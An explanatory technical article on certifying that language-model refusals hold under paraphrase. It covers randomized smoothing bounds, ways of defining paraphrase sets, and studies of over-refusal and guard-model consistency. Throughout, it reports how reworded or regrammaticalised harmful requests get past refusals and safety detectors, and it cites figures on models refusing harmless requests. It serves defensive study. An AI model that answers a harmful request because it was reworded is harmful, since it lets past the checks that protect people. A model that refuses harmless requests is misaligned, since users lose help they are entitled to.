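# Certifying that language-model refusals remain stable under meaning-preserving paraphrase

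## What it means to certify a refusal

Companies train their chat assistants to decline some requests, such as requests for help with a crime. A refusal is an answer that declines the request and withholds what the user asked for. Whether a model refuses often depends on the wording, and a jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Certification aims to rule out such failures beforehand for a whole set of wordings, using a proof or a statistical bound. Much of the mathematics comes from image recognition. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) calls a classifier certifiably robust if, for any input, one can easily obtain a guarantee that the prediction stays the same throughout some set around that input.

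Suppose a model refuses to answer "How do I open my neighbour's front door without a key while she is away?" and "My neighbour is travelling. What opens a locked front door if I don't have her key?" But when a user writes "Explain how a person with no key could get into the house next door during the owner's holiday", it explains how to pick locks. The developer retrains the model, and it then refuses all three. What would prove that the model now refuses every way of asking? The developer can't try them all, because a sentence with ten words that each have five interchangeable forms already has 9,765,625 versions, before anyone changes the order of the clauses.

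### What the claim has to fix

A proof that a refusal is stable must specify which wordings count as paraphrases of the request, how to decide whether an answer is a refusal, which system is refusing, and whether the claim covers every paraphrase or only most of them.

The rewording set contains the prompts that count as saying the same thing as a given prompt. People disagree about borderline cases. If another user mentions that the neighbour asked him to come in and feed the cat, the request has arguably changed, and a helpful answer may be the right one. A proof can't rely on case-by-case judgments, so the set needs a mechanical definition. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026), for example, covers all prompts that differ from the original in at most R tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads), and assumes that nobody can alter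 a further group of "structural" tokens. That set is exact but a poor match for meaning, since the holiday wording shares few words with the first one and would fall far outside the set for any small R.

The judge is the rule, classifier or language model that labels an answer as refusal or compliance. A certificate about refusals covers only what one particular judge labels as refusals, and those labels can be wrong. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, use a keyword rule that labels a response as a refusal if it contains a phrase such as "sorry" or "cannot", and as an acceptance otherwise. That rule would label an answer as a refusal even if it began "Sorry to hear you're stuck outside" and went on to explain lock-picking. More elaborate judges also make mistakes. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) lists refusals whose safety score from the filter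 Llama Guard 3 moved by more than 0.9 when only their phrasing changed.

*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes three other ways a developer can assign the label. A detector can classify the incoming prompt as harmful, a check can confirm that the answer does not open with "sure" (the opening that most current attacks try to force), or a judge can assess the model's output. Its experiments certify only the detector, because practical certificates for judged output remain hard to get. A certified detector is useful, but its guarantee covers only a filter in front of the chat model, and a developer should describe it that way.

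The base model is the chat model or safety filter as it stands, called once per prompt. Proving things about it directly means reasoning through its internal parameters, and in 2019 Cohen and colleagues knew of no exact method that had scaled past networks with about 100,000 activations, far fewer than a chat model has. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem by adding a wrapper around the base model and certifying the combination, called the smoothed system. The wrapper makes many randomly altered copies of the user's prompt, sends each to the base model, has the judge label each result, and returns the label with the most votes. The proof turns a lopsided vote into a guarantee about nearby prompts, without assumptions about the base model's architecture.

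The guarantee applies only to the smoothed system. Cohen and colleagues write f for the base classifier and g for the smoothed one, and they explain that one can verify that g is constant around an input, while f may not be. AIhub's *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise certified defenses to data poisoning attacks* (2020) also describes the method as defining a new majority-vote classifier instead of certifying f. Suppose the wrapper deletes a few words at random from the holiday wording, and the base model refuses 58 of 60 altered copies but answers the sentence exactly as the user typed it. The smoothed system refuses, possibly with a certificate, but the chat model as shipped sees the sentence once, unaltered, and explains how to pick locks. Cohen and colleagues prove that the two systems coincide for a two-class linear classifier under Gaussian noise, but a chat model is nothing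 like one. If a developer certifies the wrapped system and ships the model without the wrapper, the certificate doesn't apply to the model people use.

Even for a single prompt, the base model may refuse only some of the time. Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models*, point out that a language model can give different outputs to identical inputs, unlike the image classifiers for which researchers built most verification techniques. Anonto and colleagues deal with this by querying at temperature 0, which makes the model choose its most probable next token each time. A developer who ships a model at a higher temperature can only state the probability of a refusal, even for one wording.

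Certificates also differ in how strong a claim they make. A worst-case certificate guarantees that a property holds for every prompt in a stated set. A distributional certificate bounds how often the property fails when prompts come from a stated distribution, such as the outputs of a particular paraphrasing program run on a particular list of requests.

Huang and colleagues distinguish verification, which checks a system against its specification, from validation, which checks that the system meets its users' needs. When certifying a refusal, the specification includes the set of rewordings and the judge. If the set is badly chosen or the judge is unreliable, a flawless proof passes verification but fails validation, because it doesn't establish whether the model will help a burglar.

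### What each kind of evidence permits a developer to state

Four kinds of evidence come up in this field, and they support quite different sentences. The figures in the table are invented for illustration.

| Evidence | What the developer may state | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| A test that finds no failure | "The model refused all 200 wordings we tried." | Every wording outside the 200 |
| An attack that finds a failure | "At least one wording gets an answer, and here it is." | How many others do, and how likely an ordinary user is to hit on one |
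| A worst-case certificate | "Our smoothed system refuses this request after any change of up to two tokens; the procedure issues a false certificate at most once in a thousand runs." | Wordings further away, and the base model on its own |
| A distributional certificate | "With 97.5% confidence, the model refuses at least 99% of the wordings that this generator produces." | Which wordings make up the rest, and wordings that the generator rarely or never produces |

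A failed attack belongs in the top row, however much effort went into it. Cohen and colleagues observe that it shows only that this particular attack found nothing, and that stronger attacks later broke many defences that had looked sound. In a recent case, Chen and colleagues ran a strengthened attack on Llama-3-8B with 50 harmful requests. None of the four deterministic defences they tried preserved any refusals, while three randomized defences preserved between 64% and 82%. Chen and colleagues expect the true figure for the randomized defences to be low, because the attacker may append twenty tokens, enough to make a harmful question look harmless to a detector. They suspect that randomness only makes a successful attack harder to find. In their scheme, an attack gives an upper bound on robustness and a certificate gives a lower bound.

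Researchers disagree about which certificate is worth pursuing. In *Lumos*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) argue that practical certification of language models has to be statistical, because local failures are inevitable across so large a space of inputs, and methods that need a model's parameters neither scale to modern systems nor work on proprietary ones. They call statistical certification over a distribution of prompts the strongest guarantee attainable in real deployments. This is persuasive for a base model and a broad range of prompts, but it goes too far as a general claim, because smoothing yields worst-case certificates and needs only the ability to query a model. Chen and colleagues certify a smoothed safety detector built on GPT-4o against an average of 2.02 token changes on a benchmark of harmful requests. That is very few changes, but an attacker who stays within the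 certified number cannot succeed by any method, except for the small chance that the certificate is false.

So the practical choice is between certifying refusal for all of a small set of paraphrases and for most of a large one, and it depends on who picks the wording. Ordinary users phrase requests more or less as they come to mind, so an average refusal rate is informative for them. An attacker keeps trying until one phrasing works, and even when the average refusal rate is high, many prompts can have such a phrasing. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) reports that two GPT-4-series models refused more than 94% of the time overall, yet about a third of the refused base prompts had at least one variation that escaped refusal.

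### Two directions, and decisions that are stably wrong

A model should keep refusing a harmful request when someone rewords it, and keep answering a harmless one. Refusing a harmless request is called over-refusal, as when a model refuses to answer "How do I kill a frozen program?" but explains how to close one. To study how rewording affects over-refusal, Anonto and colleagues use ParaGuard, a collection of about 10,000 prompts meant to be harmless, grouped into clusters of paraphrases. They stress that how often a model refuses is separate from how consistently it refuses, and that a model can be both strict and consistent.

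A system that refuses everything is perfectly stable, and every certificate of refusal for it would be true, but a system that answers everything is just as stable. The smoothing theorem applies to whichever label wins the vote, so if the base model answers most altered copies of a burglary question, the smoothed system receives a certificate of compliance. Someone has to decide separately which label is right.

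For this reason Cohen and colleagues report certified accuracy, which counts an example only if the prediction is both correct and provably stable. On ImageNet photographs, one of their smoothed classifiers reached a certified accuracy of 49% at a modest radius. When they took 10,000 votes per image at the same noise level, the classifier labelled 69% of images correctly and 30% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. Almost all the wrong labels were the smoothed classifier's own mistakes rather than sampling errors. The equivalent for refusals is a pair of figures, since either alone is easy to inflate: the share of harmful requests with a certified refusal and the share of harmless requests with a certified answer.

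The two directions can also conflict. "How do I open my neighbour's front door without a key?" and "How do I open my own front door without a key?" differ by one word. If a system holds a valid certificate that it refuses the first question under any one-word change, it must also refuse the second, even when the person asking is locked out of their own home. A larger certified set is therefore not always better, because extending it beyond prompts with the same meaning guarantees errors.

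### From a run of trials to a lower bound

Smoothing certificates and distributional certificates usually rely on the same statistical method. In a smoothing certificate, p is the probability that the base model refuses a randomly altered copy of one prompt, and in a distributional certificate, it is the probability that the model refuses a wording drawn from some generator. Developers can't compute p exactly for a large model, so they run n independent trials, count k refusals, and calculate a lower confidence bound on p.

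Cohen and colleagues compute the lower bound on p with the Clopper-Pearson method, which dates from 1934 and which Chaudhary and colleagues describe as the method that earlier certifiers of language models used. Given a tolerated error rate α and k observed refusals in n trials, one calculates how likely k or more refusals would be for each candidate value of p. The lower bound is the value at which this probability equals α, and lower values would make that many refusals even less likely. If one repeated the whole procedure many times, the bound would exceed the true p in at most a fraction α of the runs.

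When all n trials end in refusal, the calculation fits on one line. The probability of n refusals in a row is p^n, so the bound solves p^n = α, and the answer is

p ≥ α^(1/n).

At α = 0.025, one tail of a two-sided 95% interval, five refusals out of five give a lower bound on the refusal probability of 0.025^(1/5), or about 0.48. Six out of six give about 0.54. A smoothed system decides by majority, and the certification procedure of Cohen and colleagues abstains unless the lower bound exceeds one half, so six unanimous votes are the fewest that can certify a refusal at this error rate. A single dissent among the six would lower the bound to about 0.36.

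Higher floors take many more trials. At the same α, 100 straight refusals give a floor of 0.964, but a floor of 0.99 takes 368 and a floor of 0.999 takes 3,688. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) lists two major limitations of the method: it needs many samples when the true probability is close to zero or one, and the bound holds only up to the chosen confidence. Even a floor of 0.99 can leave an attacker many paraphrases that work. If the generator picks evenly among the 9,765,625 synonym versions of a ten-word sentence, up to about 97,000 of them could still get an answer.

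The bound also has conditions that are easy to break in practice. The trials must be independent draws from the same distribution. Twenty paraphrases that a language model writes as a single list do not qualify, because each depends on the ones before it. The developer must also fix n in advance rather than stop when the count looks good. *Black-Box Auditing of Epistemic Reliability in Multi-Agent Debate Distillation* (2026) removes this last restriction for unbroken runs of success. After t straight successes on one stated paraphrase distribution, it gives the lower bound η^(1/t), where η takes the place of α. It proves that, with probability at least 1 − η, the bound holds at every t up to a preset maximum, so an auditor may stop at any point. However, the first failure drops the bound to zero for the rest of the run.

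## Defining which rewordings count, and measuring how refusals vary across them

Researchers must choose a set of rewordings before they can count refusals or prove anything about them. There are five main ways to choose the set, and all of them misclassify some pairs of prompts.

### Five ways to draw the line

A synonym list defines the set of rewordings most cleanly. It specifies the permitted replacements for each word, so a program can enumerate every rewording and a proof can cover them all. But whether two words mean the same thing depends on the sentence. "Charge" and "bill" are synonyms on an invoice, but "How do I charge my neighbour's phone?" and "How do I bill my neighbour's phone?" are different questions. The list also leaves out most real paraphrases, because people who rephrase a question usually change its structure as well.

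A sentence encoder allows looser matching. It turns a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and two prompts count as the same if the cosine of the angle between their embeddings exceeds a threshold. A cosine of 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction. Embeddings reflect the topic of a sentence more reliably than who does what to whom. "How do I get into my neighbour's house?" and "How do I keep my neighbour out of my house?" would probably have similar embeddings, though only the first raises a safety concern.

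Two-way entailment is stricter. A classifier checks whether each sentence follows from the other, which should catch a paraphrase that adds or drops a condition. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, use it as the last of several filters in a study of factual and mathematical questions. GPT-4.1-mini writes the paraphrases, a program keeps only those whose word overlap with the original is below 0.8, GPT-4.1-mini then checks that both versions ask for exactly the same information, and the entailment classifier applies a threshold of 0.75 in both directions. But entailment relates statements, which can be true or false, and most prompts are questions or commands. "Is it legal to pick a lock?" and "Is it illegal to pick a lock?" ask for the same fact but have opposite yes-or-no answers, and it is unclear whether either entails the other.

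The fourth way is to let a language model rewrite the prompt and accept whatever passes a filter. This reaches far more wordings than a synonym list does, but nobody can enumerate them, and the filter may miss the same changes in meaning that the rewriter does. *Guarding the Meaning* used one small model, Qwen 1.5 4B, for both rewriting and filtering. A safety-trained rewriter also tends to refuse or distort harmful requests. It might turn "How do I get into my neighbour's house without her knowing?" into "How do I ask my neighbour whether I may come in?", and an equally cautious filter might accept the change.

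Human judgement is the standard that the other four try to imitate, but it is slow and people disagree. *Guarding the Meaning* presents "I am sorry, I cannot answer that." and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations." as equivalent, and counts it as a fault that a safety filter gave them safety scores of 0.98 and 0.41 respectively. But the second sentence implies that the user asked for something unsafe, and the first doesn't. When Faghih and colleagues had people check about 1,250 pairs that had passed all their filters, agreement ranged from 92% to 98% across datasets. An error rate of a few percent has little effect on an average, but a single wrongly included prompt can make a worst-case certification fail.

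### Small steps that add up

If one wording means the same as a second, and the second the same as a third, then the first and third should mean the same too. Similarity thresholds don't guarantee this. A cosine threshold of 0.90 allows the embeddings of two wordings to be up to about 26 degrees apart. After two steps of that size in the same direction, the cosine between the first and last embeddings is 0.62. After three it is about 0.22, and after four the embeddings are more than a right angle apart.

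*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4o to rephrase harmless requests at three increasing distances from the original. One request asks for the steps to access an office filing cabinet and retrieve documents "legally and securely". The first version only rearranges the words, the second drops "legally", and the third also drops the filing cabinet and reads "Discuss how to safely obtain documents from an office environment." Either an employee retrieving their own payslip or a thief could have written the third version. One Llama 3 model that Xue and colleagues had fine-tuned to refuse harmful requests also refused 71.4% of the original harmless requests, and 70.6%, 64.3% and 45.4% of the rephrased ones at the three levels. Some apparent instability under rewording may therefore be a response to a real change in the request.

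Drift also means that a system should not certify every refusal against all prompts one small step away. It would have to refuse each of those prompts and certify those refusals in turn, continuing along the chain until it refused a request that deserves an answer. A system that handles both ends of the chain correctly must therefore leave some prompts in between uncertified. The rewording set has to be anchored to one original prompt, with a limit on the total distance from it. For word changes, certificates measure this distance by the number of words changed.

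### ParaGuard and the consistency of over-refusal

In *When Safety Blocks Sense*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) built ParaGuard, the collection of supposedly harmless paraphrases mentioned earlier, from 2,000 seed prompts sampled from three existing benchmarks (OR-Bench, USEBench and PHTest). They generated five variants of each seed by rewording, changing the register, or softening and hardening keywords. They kept a variant only if its cosine similarity to its seed was at least 0.60, its character overlap was at most 0.90 (to exclude near copies), and its automated risk score was between 0.30 and 0.70. The researchers ran each model on 10,724 prompts and identified refusals with the keyword rule described earlier. The total presumably includes some of the seeds, since 2,000 seeds can yield only 10,000 variants.

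To measure how far a model contradicts itself, Anonto and colleagues take each refused prompt r, retrieve the five accepted prompts a whose embeddings are nearest, and give each pair a score:

CS(a, r) = 0.4 × token drift + 0.1 × probability shift + 0.5 × perplexity contrast.

Token drift is the average cosine distance between the model's embeddings of corresponding tokens in the two prompts. Probability shift is the average difference between the model's next-token predictions on the two prompts. Perplexity contrast is the difference in how unlikely the two prompts are under the model, rescaled to between 0 and 1. The Confusion Index of a refused prompt is the mean of its five scores, and the model's overall index is the mean over all refused prompts. The Confusion Rate is the share of refused prompts with an index of at least 0.75, and the Confusion Depth is the standard deviation of the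 index.

| Model | Over-refusal | Confusion Rate | Confusion Index | Confusion Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (two sizes) | up to about 62% (13B) | 48–50% | about 0.75 | about 0.028 |
| Mistral | 4–5% | about 41% (7B) | about 0.74 (7B) | 0.038–0.040 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.9% | 2.45% | low | – |
| Qwen 3 8B | close to Mistral 7B | near zero | low | – |

Among OpenAI's models, GPT-3.5-turbo resembles Llama 2, with a high index and a sizeable rate, and GPT-4o-mini resembles the Qwen models. The reasoning model o3 refuses more often but has a lower Confusion Rate than Llama 2. Comparing Mistral 7B with Qwen 3 8B best supports separating strictness from consistency, because the two refuse about equally often. Over-refusal also varies widely outside ParaGuard. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports rates from 0.26% to 40.70% for 21 models on OR-Bench, and finds almost no correlation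 between over-refusal and harmful compliance.

The confusion figures should be read with caution because the accepted neighbours used to calculate them may not be paraphrases of the refused prompt. The published algorithm puts all accepted prompts into one search index and takes the nearest five, without requiring them to come from the same cluster as the refused prompt or meet a minimum similarity. A cluster holds at most a seed and five variants, so all five neighbours can come from the right cluster only if it is complete and the model accepted every other prompt in it. That must be rare for Llama 2 13B, which refuses about 62% of prompts. A model that refuses every prompt in a cluster is consistent, but each refusal still gets a confusion score based on five neighbours from other clusters.

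The formula makes this worse because all three terms grow as the two prompts diverge, and identical prompts would score zero. Anonto and colleagues want to capture how differently a model processes two prompts that mean the same thing, which is reasonable when they do. When they don't, a high index may only reflect that the nearest accepted prompt was about something else. The cut-off matters too. Llama 2's average index is right at the 0.75 threshold, so any symmetrical spread of scores would give a Confusion Rate near one half. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, moving the threshold by 0.028 would change the rate to about 16% or 84%, depending on the direction.

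ParaGuard's own contents suggest that a cosine threshold of 0.60 is not strict enough for "same meaning". Anonto and colleagues describe one subset, 436 prompts with low similarity to the seed and high character overlap, as having semantic drift, yet all of them had passed the gate. Two variants of one seed can also be much further from each other than from the seed, since a cosine of 0.60 allows each to lie 53 degrees from the seed in opposite directions.

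Anonto and colleagues say, based on the same subsets measured on Mistral 7B, that refusals of risky-looking prompts are the most coherent, with a Confusion Rate of about 28% against about 60% for safe paraphrases. These percentages come from very small counts, five of 18 refusals in the risky-looking subset and 19 of 32 in the subset of close, low-risk paraphrases. Another low-risk subset, whose wording differs more from the seeds, has a rate of 27% (three of 11). If there is a pattern, it follows shared wording rather than risk. The share of verified paraphrase clusters in which the model both answers and refuses would be a simpler statistic and would avoid most of these problems.

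### Harmful requests

A model may refuse a prompt on one run and comply on another, so the effect of rewording has to be compared with how much responses vary when the wording stays the same. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B on 876 harmful prompts, each under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature. For 32% of the prompts, the decision changed at least once among refusal, partial compliance and compliance. A similar measure using a second judge gave 27%. A study that samples each paraphrase once at an ordinary temperature could easily mistake this variation for an effect of phrasing.

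In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of rewording from random variation between runs. They wrote four more versions of each of 370 harmful requests: a paraphrase made by translating into a distant language and back, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect reframing. They sent identical text to five models at temperature 0. Resending the original wording five times to two of the models produced no new unsafe answers to any of the 370 requests. But between 5% and 13% of requests, depending on the model, got a safe answer in the original wording and an unsafe one in at least one other version.

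Different requests failed in different versions, which the averages had largely hidden. No version was the most dangerous for every model. Six of the 20 comparisons showed statistically significant effects, and most of those effects made the model safer. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, 14.9% of requests got an unsafe answer as first worded and 27.8% in at least one of the five versions. Keeping only the versions that a judge rated as preserving the intent lowered the second figure to 25.9%, so changes in intent explain little of the increase. Rewording also appears to trigger refusals of harmless requests. When Zhou and colleagues ran 250 harmless prompts through the same procedure, between 6% and 18% went from an answer to a refusal. The evidence is limited because three of the four rewordings rely on the same translation machinery, and the models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, two Gemini 2.5 models and DeepSeek-V3)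 are no longer new.

Grammar alone can have a larger effect. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write seven grammatical variants of 100 harmful requests, checked them by hand, and drew ten answers per prompt from each of 16 open models. A request counted as a failure if any of the ten answers was harmful. Compared with the original commands, the worst grammatical form raised the failure rate by 15 points for Tulu-3 70B and 71 points for Apertus 8B, with the other models in between. Larger models were not reliably better. A simple probe of the models' internal states was only about 70% accurate at separating harmful from harmless requests, but its accuracy was similar for every form. This suggests that the models still represented the harm internally but did not refuse because of it. The training data consisted mostly of commands, and adding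 more varied grammar cut one worst-case failure rate from 85% to 8%.

Failures also concentrate on particular requests. In *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, which used 25 variants of each base prompt, GPT-4o complied with 4.4% of variants. If every variant had independently carried the same risk, about 67% of base prompts would have had at least one successful variant, but only 28% did. GPT-4o complied with 16% of variants asking for the text of a ransomware note and none of those asking for malware code. Some variants also ask for less than the base prompt, for instance only a high-level description, and a model that supplies one has arguably answered a milder question.

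A model can also stop refusing without giving a harmful answer. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) tests the Qwen3.5 models on harmful prompts with a word substituted. For the 27-billion-parameter model, refusals fell by 7.6 percentage points (95% interval 5.0 to 10.3), while the share of answers that a safety classifier labeled harmful rose by only 0.4 points. On one set of prompts, the drop in refusals was 15.7 points for the smallest model and shrank with model size, but on a second set the largest model's drop of 24.2 points was as large as any other model's.

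In a deployed product, a refusal may come from a separate input classifier rather than the chat model. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) put 7,664 prompts to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. A classifier stopped 794 of them before the model could answer, and the model itself wrote 790 refusals. An outside source had labelled 517 of the stopped prompts harmless. The study doesn't test paraphrases, but in a paraphrase test of such a product, about half the refusals would come from the classifier.

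### Safety filters under paraphrase

*Guarding the Meaning* tests six open guard models, which score a chat model's answers for safety. It rewords the answers rather than the prompts, so it is more relevant to the judge than to the rewording set. Its main measure is the label flip rate, the share of original answers for which at least one paraphrase changes the label. Fewer than 1% of the answers that a guard model had confidently scored as safe flipped, compared with between 36% and 75% of those it had confidently scored as unsafe. Flips from unsafe to safe are the dangerous ones because they let harmful text past the guard model. Values such as 50.00% and 75.00% suggest that few answers were confidently scored as unsafe, so the exact rates for that group are unreliable.

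The proposed remedy needs no human labels. For each group of paraphrases, the training procedure computes one target score and penalises the filter for the average distance between its scores and that target. When the target was the mean, the filters became very consistent, but partly because they drifted towards calling everything safe, and their accuracy on a separate benchmark fell. The final method therefore sets the target according to the skew of the scores. If a few paraphrases score much safer than the rest, the target is the 25th percentile. If a few score much less safe, it is the 75th, and for a balanced group it is the 40th. Averaged over three confidence bands, the flip rate of the larger Llama Guard 3 fell from 44.5% to 24.7%, and that of the smaller ShieldGemma fell from 35.0% to 6.5%. Accuracy improved for five of the six filters.

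These gains carry over only partly to styles absent from training, such as legalese or pirate talk. On those styles, Llama Guard 3's flip rate fell from 58% to 37% on confidently unsafe answers but rose from 6.5% to 10.0% on confidently safe ones. The larger Granite Guardian's flip rate on confidently safe answers rose from 18.9% to 26.9%.

Filters that screen prompts have the same problem. *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests* (Punjabi, ICML 2026) audited five production detectors on 150 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. At their default thresholds, the detectors rejected between 5% and 92% of the harmless paraphrases.

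The audit relies on a permutation test. In its standard form, such a test takes a harmless prompt and m paraphrases of it, scores all m + 1 wordings, and counts how many paraphrases score at least as high as the original. With that count written as c, the p-value is

p = (1 + c) / (m + 1).

Wordings are exchangeable if every ordering of them was equally likely beforehand. The original is then equally likely to take any rank, so with 19 paraphrases it ranks first one time in 20. Flagging a prompt only when p is at most 0.05 therefore limits false alarms to 5%, regardless of how the detector works or how small the sample is. The p-values for the five detectors differed clearly from the uniform distribution that exchangeability predicts, with maximum gaps in cumulative probability of 0.13 to 0.28. However, part of that gap could come from the paraphraser, since machine-written rewordings may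 differ in style from the originals, in which case the wordings were not exchangeable to begin with.

Punjabi also uses the idea to set a separate threshold for each prompt. This reduced false alarms to 11–23%, but it also reduced detection on JailbreakBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, from 36–100% to 10–42%. Llama Guard 4 detected 42%, while the other four detectors fell to 10–14%, close to the lowest rate the method allows. Punjabi interprets this difference as a sign of which detectors have learned to ignore phrasing. The low rates may instead arise because paraphrases of a harmful prompt are also harmful, so the prompt has little chance of standing out against a threshold based on them.

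## How randomized smoothing turns repeated votes into a guarantee

A base model's decision can flip when a single word changes. A vote over many damaged copies of the prompt changes less, because similar prompts yield mostly the same damaged copies. Suppose a wrapper blanks out each word with a probability of 90%. "How do I open my neighbour's front door without a key?" and "How do I open my own front door without a key?" differ in one word, so blanking that word makes them identical. This happens nine times out of ten, and the resulting copies affect both votes equally. The refusal rates for the two questions can therefore differ by at most ten percentage points, whichever base model is used.

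### From altered copies to a refusal probability

The wrapper draws its copies of a prompt x from the smoothing kernel K(x), a probability distribution over altered texts. Write g(x) for the probability that the base model refuses a copy drawn from K(x). The smoothed system refuses x if g(x) exceeds a threshold, normally one half. Certifying a refusal takes three steps:

1. Draw n independent copies of x from the kernel, run the base model on each, and count the results that the judge labels as refusals.
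2. Compute the Clopper-Pearson lower bound on g(x) from the count. Call this bound p_A.
3. Subtract the largest loss of refusal probability that a change of d tokens could cause. If the remainder still exceeds the threshold, the smoothed system refuses every prompt within d token changes of x. The largest d that passes is the certified radius.

Cohen and colleagues first use 100 copies to guess which label will win, then draw a fresh sample, 100,000 copies in their experiments, to estimate that label's probability. Using the same sample for both steps would tend to make the estimate too high. A developer who only wants to certify refusals can skip the guess, because the label is fixed beforehand.

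The first two steps involve only the original prompt. Nobody has to find the attacker's wording or run the base model on it. Other wordings enter only in the third step, which is a calculation about the kernel.

### The most a rewording can take away

Let f(z) be the probability that the base model refuses the altered text z, and P(z | x) the probability that prompt x produces z. Each prompt's refusal probability is an average of f over its own copies, so for a reworded prompt x′

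g(x) − g(x′) = Σ f(z) [P(z | x) − P(z | x′)],

where the sum runs over all possible altered texts. The difference is greatest if the base model refuses every text that x produces more often than x′ does, and answers all the others. It then equals the total variation distance between the two kernels, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. No base model can lose more than that, and therefore

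g(x′) ≥ g(x) − TV(K(x), K(x′)).

The distance depends on the kernel and the two prompts alone, so computing it takes no calls to the model.

It is easiest to work out for masking. The masking kernel replaces each token, independently and with probability β, by a mask symbol. If x and x′ differ in d tokens, the kernel hides all d of them with probability β^d, and then nothing distinguishes the copies of one prompt from those of the other. Otherwise at least one differing token remains visible, and the copy can have come from only one of the prompts. The total variation distance is therefore 1 − β^d, which gives

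g(x′) ≥ p_A − (1 − β^d).

Suppose the base model refuses all of 1,000 altered copies. At an error rate of α = 0.001, the lower bound on the refusal probability is p_A = 0.001^(1/1000), or 0.993. If the kernel masks 90% of tokens, six changes lower this bound to 0.993 − (1 − 0.9^6) = 0.525, which is still a majority, while seven lower it to 0.471, so the certified radius is six. If the kernel masks half the tokens, a single change lowers the bound to 0.493, and the certificate covers only the original prompt. More votes would not increase either radius, because even if p_A were exactly 1, masking 90% would still certify only six changes, and masking half would end in a tie after one.

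### Lowering the refusal threshold

A developer can have the smoothed system refuse when at least 10% of the votes are refusals, rather than requiring a majority. An attacker then has to push the refusal probability below 0.1 instead of 0.5. With 90% masking and the same 1,000 unanimous votes, this raises the certified radius from 6 tokens to 21.

This makes over-refusal more likely, because a harmless prompt now gets an answer only if more than 90% of its copies do. Suppose the base model answers all 1,000 copies of a harmless question. Under the majority rule, the smoothed system's answer is certified for up to six changed tokens, by symmetry. Under the 10% rule, the same inequality shows that one changed token could lower the answer probability from 0.993 to 0.893, below the required 0.9, so the certified radius for answers drops from six to zero.

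The table gives certified radii, in changed tokens, for 1,000 unanimous votes at α = 0.001. The last column is for the eleven-word question about the neighbour's door, with each word counted as one token.

| Tokens masked | Refusals, 50% threshold | Refusals, 10% threshold | Answers, 10% threshold | Copies with every word blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0.05% |
| 75% | 2 | 7 | 0 | 4% |
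| 90% | 6 | 21 | 0 | 31% |
| 95% | 13 | 43 | 1 | 57% |

The last column shows why the large radii are mostly out of reach. With 90% masking, about 31% of the copies of the neighbour question are blank, so a base model can refuse all 1,000 copies only if it also refuses blank text. A harmless eleven-word question produces blank copies just as often, and under the 10% rule those copies alone would be enough for the system to refuse it. A certificate for 21 changed tokens on an eleven-word prompt is valid only because the system refuses every prompt of that length.

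Masking a fixed number of words avoids blank copies, though not the underlying problem. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising*, use this kind of kernel. If a prompt has L words, the kernel hides h of them and an attacker changes d, the largest possible loss is the chance that at least one changed word stays visible:

Δ = 1 − C(L − d, L − h) / C(L, L − h),

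where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For the neighbour question with ten of the eleven words hidden, Δ is d/11, and 1,000 unanimous refusals certify five changes. But each copy then contains a single word, so the base model would have to refuse "do" and "a" on their own.

More realistic gains come from helping the base model cope with damaged text. Zhang and colleagues ask the language model to fill in the masked words before it classifies the sentence. The proof still holds because the repair step and the classifier together count as the base model. With the Alpaca model and changes to at most 5% of the words, this raised certified accuracy over plain masking by 11.5% on film-review sentiment and 26.3% on news topics. When the kernel hides many words, guessing them can change the meaning, so the method deletes the mask symbols instead. Neither task involves refusals,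 where repair may be riskier. In one case shown by Chen and colleagues, a repair model changed a request to "hack into" a corporate network into one to "log into" it. This helps if a chat model is about to answer, but a detector would then miss a harmful request.

### Gaussian noise and a sharper bound

Smoothing began with images, where the natural alteration is Gaussian noise: the wrapper adds a random number with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Cohen and colleagues proved that, with two labels, the smoothed classifier's decision cannot change within a distance of

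R = σ Φ⁻¹(p_A),

where distance is the ordinary Euclidean length of the change and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For p_A = 0.993, the radius is 2.46σ. The total variation inequality certifies only 1.33σ from the same votes. Even with p_A equal to 1 it would stop at 1.35σ, although the true radius is then infinite.

The inequality gives such a loose bound because its worst case is a base model that refuses only the texts that x produces more often than x′. Such a model would usually refuse less than 99.3% of x's copies, the rate that the developer measured. A model with the measured rate must also refuse some texts that x′ produces often, and those refusals raise the rate for x′.

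The sharper bound assumes the worst base model that matches the measured rate. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1930s result on the most powerful way to tell two distributions apart, identifies this model. For Gaussian noise, the worst model splits the space with a flat boundary perpendicular to the attacker's change. Its refusal probability at distance r is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ), and setting this equal to one half gives the radius above.

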